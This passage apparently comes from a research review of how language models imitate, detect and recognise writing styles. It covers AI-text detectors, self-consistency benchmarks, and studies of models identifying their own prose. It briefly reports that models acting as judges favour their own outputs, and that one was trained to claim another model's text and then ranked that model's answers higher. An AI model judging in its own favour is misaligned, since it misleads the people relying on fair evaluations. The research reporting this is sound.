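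Both experiments train a separate network for each author, unlike a chatbot that writes like Austen on request. An earlier method, which Huang and colleagues include for comparison, used one shared network with a separate output for each author. It averaged 72.4%, the lowest of the five methods. That design also differs from giving one chatbot two prompts, so its result doesn't settle how well prompting would work. The evidence for likelihood scoring of authors is strong when researchers have trained a model on each candidate's writing, but much weaker when they give the model only a short instruction.

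### Machine-written text as a style

A model also has a default style, which it uses when nobody asks for a particular one, and researchers have studied how to recognise this style for longer than they have studied imitation. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and outlet. To detect its articles, they trained a classifier on top of Grover's own activations, using 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 real ones. The classifier was right 92% of the time, while the best detectors built on other models reached 73%.

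Part of Grover's lead came from its size, though the result is often used to illustrate the idea that a generator is its own best detector. The version of Grover that scored 92% had 1.5 billion weights, while its rivals had at most 355 million. A Grover of roughly the rivals' size scored 79.5% on the same articles, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. That is still a clear lead, but it came from a trained detector, not from Grover's probabilities.

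Zellers and colleagues attribute the lead partly to how programs sample. To avoid nonsense, many programs discard the least likely tokens at every step. Suppose that the discarded tokens together hold 5% of the probability, and that human writers choose one of them 5% of the time. A human passage of 200 tokens then has about a 1 in 28,500 chance (0.95²⁰⁰) of avoiding them all, whereas a machine passage always avoids them. Only the generator's own probabilities show exactly which tokens were discarded. Some of what Grover detected was therefore an effect of sampling, which no reader would call a writing style.

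Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used probabilities without training a classifier. The obvious method is to call a text machine-written if the model gives it a high probability, but a bland paragraph by a person gets one too. DetectGPT instead compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself:

1. A second model replaces pairs of neighbouring words until it has changed about 15% of the text. It does this up to 100 times, starting from the original each time.
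2. The suspected generator scores the original and all the copies.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average log-probability from the original's, and divides by a measure of how much the copies vary.

If the original has a log-probability of −300 nats and the copies average −320, the original is close to a local peak in probability. That is typical of the model's own output, because the program drew the wording from these same probabilities. A person's wording was not drawn from them, so changing it may raise the probability as well as lower it. The copies keep roughly the same content, so they serve as a baseline, as the plain prompt does in the Bayes comparison.

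The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 50%. DetectGPT reached 95% on news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, while the best earlier method that needed no training reached 81%. DetectGPT's score dropped when a model other than the generator supplied the probabilities, as expected if its advantage comes from the generator's own probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues compare the effect to an accidental watermark, because a model that imitates people imperfectly can be identified by how it chooses between phrasings that a person would consider equally good.

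Later methods need less computation or depend less on knowing the generator. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) uses the conditional probability of each token, which avoids scoring dozens of rewritten passages. *StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) describes Binoculars as one of the methods that contrast perplexity across models. Binoculars divides the loss of the text under one model by the loss that a second model's predictions would have at the same positions. An article about otters running a lighthouse contains improbable words whoever wrote it. But a second model given the first half of the article will predict otters too, so the division removes much of the effect of the strange subject.

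In 2026 these detectors work very well in some conditions and hardly at all in others. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) lists their main weaknesses as needing a reference model and performing worse when the generator is unknown or the text has been edited. Needing a reference model is a practical problem with commercial chatbots, because outsiders usually can't use the chatbot's underlying model to score a text. Even on ordinary, unedited text, performance varies widely by generator. In tests of seven detectors that need no training, reported in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 99% on text by ChatGPT but only 55% on text by an older model called BLOOMZ.

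### When the machine imitates one writer

As a model gets better at imitating Austen, it gives better evidence on whether a page is in her style but worse evidence on whether she wrote it. If the imitation were perfect, its pages would have the same distribution as hers, and no test could tell them apart. Gao and colleagues found that some detectors of machine text scored far below 50%, whereas this argument suggests that they would drift towards 50% as imitations improve.

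They built two sets of imitations. For the literary set, they trained three small base models further on passages by one author at a time, using Austen, Dickens, Dostoevsky, Plato, Shaw, Swift and Twain. The trained models continued real passages from their first 30 tokens, and the detectors had to tell the continuations from the originals. For the blog set, four larger models continued blog posts in the same way, with one to three other posts by the same blogger in the prompt. These are some of the AUROC figures, in per cent:

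| Detector | ChatGPT, ordinary text | Claude Sonnet 4, blogs | GPT-4o, blogs | Llama 3.1 8B, literary | Qwen3 4B, literary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 99 | 85 | 58 | 33 | 9 |
| Average log-probability | 94 | 72 | 42 | 37 | 9 |
| Entropy of predictions | 26 | 37 | 63 | 55 | 76 |

A detector with an AUROC of 9% still has information, since reversing all its verdicts would give 91%. But somebody would have to know in advance that the text might be an imitation of this kind, and the same reversal would make the detector perform very badly on ordinary text.

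Gao and colleagues call this feature inversion. Most of these detectors rely on ordinary machine text tending to be more predictable than human writing. Their evidence suggests that the imitations were more varied and less coherent than ordinary machine text, so the usual sign of machine writing appeared in the human author's text instead. In GPT-2's activations, they found a direction along which the difference between machine and human text changes sign between the two settings. Across 45 subsets of the data, the difference along this direction was closely related to detector performance for six of the seven detectors, with absolute rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.87.

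Another of their tests is relevant to the risk of caricature. They trained a classifier on human text alone to tell ordinary prose from Austen's, then applied it to machine text. It rated machine-written continuations of news stories as more ordinary than the real stories, and imitations of Austen as more like Austen than her own writing. The model exaggerated the style in both cases, though only slightly on this measure.

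The cause of the inversion is less certain than the inversion itself. No generator appears in both the ordinary and the imitation sets, so differences between the models, rather than imitation, may explain some of the change. The literary imitators were base models, whose output is less predictable than a chatbot's even when they aren't imitating anyone. The originals may also have been unusually easy to predict, because Austen and Dickens are widely available online and a scoring model may have memorised some of the passages. The weaker and less regular effect on blogs fits all of these explanations.

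The results also don't count against the Bayes argument itself, because none of the seven detectors compares the text's probability under the trained imitator with its probability under a separate model of the real author. They score the text with a general language model and treat scores in one direction as signs of machine writing. The results undermine only the assumption that predictable text is machine-written.

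### A footprint that survives the instruction to vary it

Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They showed Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 real Amazon reviews and asked for new ones in each reviewer's style. The generated reviews still resembled one another more than they resembled the reviewers' own writing.

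Their detector is a network that turns a handful of texts into a list of numbers representing their style, without using the generator's probabilities. They trained it on comments by five million Reddit users, so that samples by the same person get more similar numbers than samples by different people. The training data included no labelled machine text. They then tested whether, given ten short texts by a model, it could find other groups of ten by the same model among groups by people. Over five kinds of text, including the reviews, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of the human groups. A network that represents meaning scored 0.72 on the same task, so most of the success probably came from style.

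The two findings are compatible. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared many habits at once and had examples of the model's writing for reference, whereas the detectors that failed each relied on a narrow measure of predictability. Gao and colleagues could separate human from machine text in both settings with simple classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations. The imitations still differed from human text, but the fixed rule for detecting the difference no longer applied. The studies also involved different kinds of imitation. Further training changes a model's weights and prompting does not, so training may well disturb the model's habits more.

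The Amazon result also bears on whether the chatbot can imitate a reviewer's style. An imitation can convince a casual reader and still be closer to the chatbot's usual prose than to the reviewer's, so a detector may be right not to group it with the reviewer's real work.

### Writers and editors

Even "machine-written" covers more than one style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 that eight models had written from scratch, in five domains from Wikipedia articles to short stories. They also had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts following 31 requests, such as correcting the grammar or making the text more concise, which produced 273,420 edited versions for analysis. They described every text by 14 simple features and fitted a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted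 features.

The classifier distinguished machine texts written from scratch from human texts 91.7% of the time. Two features mattered almost everywhere. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, was on average two standard deviations higher in the machine texts, and entropy was one standard deviation higher. Entropy here measures how evenly a text uses its different words, not how uncertain the model was about each next token. A chatbot can be very confident about each token and still use a wide vocabulary.

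The same features kept mattering across models, but the strength of the footprint varied. Accuracy was 99% for a small Qwen model and 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model by OpenAI. It was 82% for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini, which are newer than most of the others. For GPT-5.4-mini, lexical diversity was only the fourth most useful feature. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how visible the footprint is in the strongest ones.

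Editing had a different effect. Lexical diversity rose only a little, and entropy fell instead of rising. The largest change was in lexical density, the share of content words, which dropped by 3.1 standard deviations. Shan and colleagues measured this against the spread of the changes, not the spread between texts, so it means that nearly every edit lowered density, not that the drop was large compared with the differences between texts. The drop is obvious to someone who has the original for comparison, but a reader with only the edited version has to judge whether its density is low for this writer, and density varies between writers.

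That explains why the 14 features separated edited texts almost perfectly from fully machine-written ones (an AUROC of 98%), but much less well from human ones (80%). EditLens, a neural detector trained to measure editing, reached 97% in separating edited texts from human ones. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 91% of the edited ones. If 100 essays in 1,000 had gone through an AI editor, it would flag 91 of them along with 45 that had not, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

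An edited text has two sources, but the simple Bayes comparison assumes only one. When Shan and colleagues gave a classifier three options, most of its mistakes on edited texts were to label them human. A detector whose only options are "human" and "machine" has no option for an edited text, just as the pirate detector had no prompt for a history of piracy.

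## When asked, do models recognise the style they have just written?

Chatbot users rarely see the model's probabilities, so if they want to know whether a comment is sarcastic, they ask. If being able to produce a style brings the ability to recognise it, models should find it easiest to recognise a style in their own writing, because the text contains whatever the model takes the style to be. In the usual test, a model writes something in a style and then, in a separate query with no record of having written it, judges whether the text has that style. Generator–validator consistency is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the original request.

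### Keeping the model from always saying yes

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, ran such tests on six tasks, from arithmetic to rewriting a sentence in a given style. If a model were told to make a sentence funnier and then asked whether the new version was funnier than the original, it could score 100% by answering yes every time.

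They prevented this in two ways. In some tasks they varied the request, asking the model for a right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. For humour, that would mean asking at random for a funnier or a less funny version, then asking whether the result is funnier than the original. A model that always says "true" then scores about 50%. In other tasks, including style, they showed the model the original and its own rewrite as options A and B, in random order, and asked which had more of the style. A model that always picks A also scores about 50%.

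In one example, the original sentence is "The economy is bad", and the rewrite changes "bad" to "so bad you could use a dollar bill to light a fire". In June 2023 tests, GPT-4 picked its own rewrite 94.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 92.6% of the time. Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, did so 74.6% of the time.

The same GPT-4 reached only 62% on a task called plan arithmetic. In one example, a model was given 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and had to change one number, either to make the total 52 (changing the 4 to a 1 works) or to make it something else. It then had to judge whether the new sum was correct. Models of that period therefore contradicted themselves much less often about style than about arithmetic. However, the arithmetic task required judging a single answer, while the style task only required choosing between two texts.

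That choice was also easy, because "The economy is bad" is hard to mistake for humour. A model could pick the right option by looking for exaggeration, or just the longer sentence, without being able to tell a joke from a melodramatic complaint. A harder test would pair the humorous rewrite with a vivid or angry rewrite of the same sentence. GPT-4 was also choosing between its own prose and that of a weaker model, Alpaca-30B, which wrote the original sentences. It may have recognised or preferred its own for reasons unrelated to humour.

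### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues then tried to raise Alpaca's consistency without human labels. They had it write and judge, threw away the cases where the verdict didn't match the request, and trained it on both the writing and the judging from the rest. After three rounds, its consistency on style rose from 75.9% to 93.9%. Training on all the cases, including the mismatched ones, did not help.

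The improvement carried over to styles that were not in the training data. After Alpaca was trained on 40 styles, its consistency on 12 others rose from 65.9% to 87.1%. Many of the 12 were similar to styles it had trained on, though. For example, it was tested on "humorous" and "wry" after training on "witty", "punning" and "satirical", and on "motivational" after training on "inspirational".

Training also raised the accuracy of Alpaca's style judgements from 75.4% to 85.3%, while the quality of its rewrites, graded by GPT-4, stayed about the same (89.2% before and 88.4% after). Since nobody gave Alpaca the right answers, this suggests that it already had information about style that it was not using when asked, which gives some support to the weak form of the claim.

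However, agreement rose much more than accuracy. If 88.4% of the rewrites had the requested style, 85.3% of the verdicts were right, and the two kinds of error were independent, the verdict would match the request in about 77% of cases, including those where both the rewrite and the verdict were wrong. In fact, it matched in 93.9%. If both accuracy figures describe the same sort of text, Alpaca had partly learned to classify its failed rewrites as having the requested style.

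### Defining a device and spotting one

Examples written by other people are a stricter test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The literary techniques included the haiku, slant rhyme (a near rhyme), asyndeton (leaving out conjunctions, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered") and accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants).

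The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use them in three ways:

- **Classifying:** For each literary technique, the models judged five real examples and five false ones, one at a time. Some came from poetry competitions held after the models' training.
- **Generating:** The models wrote an example that met several constraints, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
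- **Editing:** The models filled a gap in a text so that it did or did not become an example of the technique.

An examiner can trust that a student who defines a haiku correctly understands the concept, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways and a correct definition rules those out. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they may define a concept correctly and still be unable to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the sham villages of legend. In their test, the potemkin rate is the rate of wrong answers on concepts that the model has defined correctly. Across all models and concepts, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

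Models made errors more often when writing examples than when recognising them, although the two reported error rates are on different scales. The classification rate of 0.55 is doubled so that guessing scores 1, which means 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The generation rate of 0.40 is not doubled, so it means 40% were wrong. Even on the same scale, the comparison isn't quite fair, because guessing gets half the classifications right but would almost never produce a sonnet.

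Mancoridis and colleagues also had nine models write five examples and five deliberate non-examples of each concept, then judge them in separate queries. The scores are again doubled, so each is twice the share of cases in which a model contradicted its own labels. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, or about 32% and 30% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04, or about 2% each.

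The table covers only literary techniques and the seven models that took every test. It shows the percentage of answers that were wrong or contradictory, with the doubling removed.

| Model | Misclassified other people's examples | Wrote a faulty example | Contradicted its own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 25 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.5 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 | 32 | 64 | 16 |
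| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 25 | 8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.5 | 67 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 17 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 42 | 2 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash comes closest to producing what it cannot recognise. It wrote faulty examples of only two of the 12 techniques, yet misclassified 31% of other people's examples. But 69% correct is well above chance, so this does not refute the strong form of the claim. Twelve attempts are also too few to measure its writing precisely. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 made many more errors in writing than in classifying, though some of the writing errors may have come from the extra constraints.

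The 12 techniques also aren't all matters of style. A haiku requires counting syllables, and an enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote lines that didn't rhyme, then recognised that they didn't.

### Do reasoning models do better?

o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which ought to help with devices that have a checkable definition. A model can count the syllables in a haiku one by one instead of judging at a glance. But reasoning is not the whole explanation for their high self-agreement. o1-mini, an earlier reasoning model, scored 0.16 over all 32 concepts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 and DeepSeek-V3 0.13 without extended reasoning. The cleanest comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, because they share a base model. R1 contradicted itself in 2% of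 cases and V3 in 6.5%. At classifying examples by other people, R1's lead over V3 was small enough to be chance.

Self-agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself on literary techniques, but it misclassified a fifth of the examples it had not written. GPT-4o contradicted itself most often, yet it was better than most models at classifying examples written by others. As with caricature, a model with a firm but mistaken idea of slant rhyme would write examples that fit that idea and then classify them as correct.

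The non-examples in this test were probably easy too, since a model asked for something that isn't a haiku can write almost anything. Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test with harder non-examples. The models wrote general-knowledge questions, answered them, altered their answers to introduce a subtle error, and then marked both versions. This time o3-mini's verdicts were wrong in about 33% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 25%. The subject had also changed, so the subtlety of the errors may not account for the whole increase.

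All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and researchers do not appear to have repeated these tests on models from 2026. GPT-4o's 32% is therefore a poor guide to how a current chatbot would do. Newer models can pick up some differences in how texts are written. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can tell from a single text whether its author is a human or an AI.

### An older comparison with people

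Models that write well and judge badly first attracted wide attention through *The Generative AI Paradox*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Its hypothesis compares models with people. Let g be a score for generating good answers to some task and u a score for understanding them. The hypothesis is then

if g(person) = g(model), then u(person) − u(model) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model will understand the material considerably better. As mentioned earlier, 10 of the 13 language datasets fitted this pattern for at least one of the two models, but only seven did for both.

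The most striking result was on XSUM, a dataset of news summaries. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both conditions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so GPT-4 seems to have favoured the wrong summaries. Most of its mistakes were on long, difficult texts.

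Hardly any of this concerns style. The 13 datasets cover dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and logical inference. Style appears mainly in the comments of the human raters, who often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for being longer, more informative or more elegantly written. This is evidence that GPT-4 could write elegantly, but the study did not test whether it could tell elegant prose from clumsy prose.

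A follow-up study, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), had three models answer 905 trivia questions and then mark the answers without an answer key. GPT-4 did not mark about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and about 4% for Google's PaLM-2.

PaLM-2 appears the most consistent of the three models mainly because it was the most lenient. On questions it had answered correctly, it marked 262 of 313 wrong answers as correct (84%), compared with about 20% for GPT-4. A test that gave models only their own correct answers to mark would have ranked PaLM-2 first, which is why Li and colleagues included wrong answers or shuffled the options.

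### Checking a fact is not recognising a style

More recent work often finds the opposite gap, in which models check answers better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this the generation–verification gap and divides it into factual, computational and aesthetic kinds. Sudoku is an example of the computational kind, since a puzzle takes longer to solve than to check. The paper's experiments test the factual kind.

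Researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested them after every pass through the training sentences. The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name it before they lost the ability to confirm it. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

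This is consistent with *The Generative AI Paradox*, which compares models with people. A model can check answers better than it produces them and still check them worse than a person who produces equally good answers.

The result doesn't transfer directly to style, though. A faint memory of a basketball score may be enough to confirm it but not to recall it. A reported score is also either right or wrong, whereas a passage can be more or less sarcastic, and readers may disagree about how sarcastic it is. Davidson and colleagues put Shakespeare's prose in the aesthetic category, as something people can recognise as brilliant but not reproduce, and they note that such qualities are hard to measure objectively. Their experiments do show that one model can acquire the two abilities at different rates, so measuring one does not measure the other.

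Reasoning also had a different effect for facts. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, perhaps because reasoning cannot recover a score that the model has not stored. It made OpenAI's models more willing to accept statements, whether true or false, and Google's Gemini 3 models less willing. If style followed the OpenAI pattern, a chatbot that reasoned for longer might find more sarcasm in both sincere and sarcastic comments.

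### What an answer in words can miss

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have the information needed for the right one. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy illustrate this with the words "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, or ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

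Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest of them versions of GPT-3.5, on predicting words, judging which of two words was more plausible, and judging grammar. Reading answers from the probabilities a model assigned to words nearly always worked at least as well as prompting the model for them. The more a prompt's question differed from predicting the next word, the less the model's answers correlated with those probabilities. They conclude that failing a prompted test does not show that a model lacks the knowledge.

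With style, there is a further reason to expect a difference. Likelihood scoring compares the text's probability under two instructions. A model that reads the text followed by "Is this pirate talk?" computes neither probability, because it processes the text only once, preceded by neither instruction. To answer well, it must have learned another way to identify pirate talk, perhaps from descriptions of how stage pirates speak.

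Song and colleagues tested whether models have special access to their own probabilities. If they do, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no sign of this in 21 models. Yet their largest models (70 billion weights or more) were more accurate about grammar when prompted than when measured by probabilities. So a prompted answer about grammar can be right without being a report of how the model itself writes, and the same may be true of style. Other models or tests might still reveal some self-access.

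Self-judgement tests also miss much because they use only the texts that a model generates. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure of consistency. It takes a set of possible answers, both likely and unlikely, and checks whether the model is more confident in accepting the ones it is more likely to generate. For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B is most likely to continue "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit.

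On questions about categories like this one, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Much of that arose because both scores generally separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. None of these tasks involved style, but someone who pastes a stranger's comment into a chatbot is in a similar position, because the chatbot might hardly ever write such a comment itself.

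Rodriguez and colleagues also raised the correlation by training, with a caveat similar to the one for Alpaca. On categories, the correlation rose to 0.94, but the model became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a synonym task, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the model almost entirely lost the ability to produce correct synonyms.

For unusual text, asking a model a well-designed question can be more accurate than using its probabilities. Pasternak tested whether models could tell which word in a sentence to stress. When the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 had to choose between two versions, it was right 95.3% of the time, well ahead of its own probabilities. Models seldom add bold type or capitals for emphasis unprompted, which may distort the probabilities of sentences that contain them. When Pasternak marked the stress with random punctuation instead,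 which models are even less likely to write, both methods became less accurate, but the accuracy of the probabilities fell more.

Models did much worse on yes-or-no questions about single sentences than on forced choices. In the experiment with random punctuation, their yes-or-no answers were close to chance. Hu and Levy also found that models judged grammar better when they saw both sentences together. This difference in format may partly explain why the results on humour and literary devices differ. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4 a flat sentence beside its own joke, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues made each model judge a single example. A user who asks a chatbot whether a comment is sarcastic usually shows it only that comment, and might get a better answer by adding a sincere version and asking which is more sarcastic.

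## Can a model recognise its own writing?

A chatbot produces its default style more reliably than any imitation, and it can't caricature that style, because whatever it writes by default is a genuine example. If models can recognise the styles they can produce, they should easily recognise their own prose. Researchers who have tested this have reached opposite conclusions.

The model judges in a new conversation, as in the tests of generator–validator consistency, but here it has to distinguish its own texts from those of people or other models. In some tests it chooses between two texts, in others it judges one text at a time, and in the hardest it picks the author from a list of names.

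### Choosing between two texts

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though half of the summaries were single sentences of no more than about 30 words. All three models found it easiest to tell their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

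A model can recognise its own text by a feature as crude as length, though. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the Llama 3 chat model wrote longer texts than people did in three of four datasets, and that it used length to decide which texts were its own. After they cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell them from other chatbots' texts. Length may still be a fair clue, since writing at length is one of the model's habits. The base version also relied on length, but it attributed the longer text to someone else.

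Quality is harder to control for than length. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on the security questions that banks ask customers. They had ten models write questions whose answers would help the models recognise themselves. One asked for an invented being with three unique powers, and another asked how often the letter "e" occurs in a sentence about a fox. All ten models answered the questions, and each then had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five.

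On some questions, a particular model identified its own answer more than 90% of the time, usually because the answer had a distinctive opening, refusal or layout. Across all the questions, however, Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently saw a difference between the answers but usually claimed Claude's. Davidson and colleagues also asked the models which answer they preferred, instead of which they had written, and got much the same results. They conclude that models pick the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it.

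### Judging one text, or naming its author

Showing a model one text at a time prevents it from simply choosing the better of two answers, but exposes another bias, towards giving the same answer whoever wrote the text. When Panickssery and colleagues asked models whether they had written a text, GPT-4 answered no almost every time, even for its own summaries, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes.

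*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, and then judged whether each text in the full set was its own. Only one text in ten was, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. Most models answered "no" nearly every time, but average accuracy was only 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones.

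A model that scores below 90% may still have some ability to recognise its own writing. Suppose that a model claims 40 of its own 100 texts and 180 of the other 900. It is right about 76% of the texts, which is worse than the 90% it would score by always saying "no". Yet it claims 40% of its own texts and only 20% of the others. If the two groups counted equally, it would score 60%, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues' figures rule out a good detector, but not a weak one like this.

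The models failed more clearly at the other task, which was to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text made little difference to their answers on the yes-or-no task.

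The models' written reasoning suggests why. The models often described GPT and Claude as the leading families and attributed polished writing to them. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because it contained "not merely X but Y", but the text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the test. GPT-5 also dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because it believed no such model had been released. A model can name itself as the author only if it knows its own name and what text under that name is like, but most of what people write about a model appears after its training data was collected.

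### Why the results conflict

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) compared the formats directly in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, using 21 models and four kinds of text: summaries, conversation, answers to safety-related questions, and computer code. They found the preference for better answers in every format. To measure it, they used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. When a model had to pick out its own text from a pair, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which its rating exceeded the other model's. They also asked the models which text was better. How often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised its own text, depending on the kind of text.

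They then estimated how accurate each model would be against an author with the same rating. These are some of the estimates, in per cent, with guessing at 50:

| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0 | 45.9 |

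The test format explains much of the disagreement between studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognises its own prose fairly well when choosing between two texts, but hardly at all when shown only one. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that a second text helps because the model can compare them. GPT-4.1, however, did better with one text.

The estimates for pairs may still overstate how well models recognise their own writing. Arena ratings reflect the preferences of the people who vote there, and a model's preferences may differ. The same training shapes how a model writes and what it rates highly, so it could prefer its own text to that of a rival with the same Arena rating and identify the text as its own for that reason, without recognising it.

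A model's accuracy depends as much on who wrote the other texts as on the format of the test. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short summaries, one at a time, half its own and half written by people. It classified 90% of them correctly. The same model scores 52.5% in the table, where the other texts came from chatbots. It is harder for a chatbot to tell its own summaries from another chatbot's than from a person's.

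Comparisons with people are less informative because people can remember what they wrote, whereas a model in a new conversation has only the text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) included a self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench*, a broad test of 18 models, and fixed the human score on it at 100% after a pilot.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In the study by St. Amand and colleagues, higher-rated models did better at choosing between two texts, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher. Part of any increase would come from their writing the better text.

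### Information that the answer leaves out

As with grammar, a model's probabilities can be more informative than its answers. Ackerman and Panickssery also computed the perplexity of every text under the Llama 3 chat model. In all four datasets, the model's own texts had substantially lower perplexity than the human ones. Yet the correlation between perplexity and the model's answers never exceeded 0.16 and was often in the wrong direction. In most cases, the model would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity. The argument from production to recognition fails here because the model's answers made little use of its probabilities.

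Models' activations also contain information about authorship. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three models with 8 billion weights one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. The researchers then used examples of known authorship to classify the same kinds of text from the models' final-layer activations, and adjusted the activations so that the models would give the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. They attribute the original failure to information lost when the model converts its activations into words. But the answer is only "yes" or "no", so a simpler explanation is that training never taught the models to use this information to answer questions about authorship.

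The effects of further training fit that explanation. After Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. St. Amand and colleagues trained on only 80 examples at a time and still saw improvements on formats and subjects not in the training data.

They also trained some models to claim another model's text as their own, and the effect of this training also carried over to new formats. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher when acting as a judge. "Mine" seems to work like any other label, which a model can learn to attach to another model's style. Success after training shows that the style is recognisable, but not that the model recognises it because it writes that way.

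Taken literally, the results for single texts refute the strong form of the claim. Qwen 3.0 80B writes in its own style by definition, but it is close to chance at telling that style from the prose of equally rated models. It scores 78.4% on pairs, which suggests that it can detect some difference, although taste may account for part of that score.

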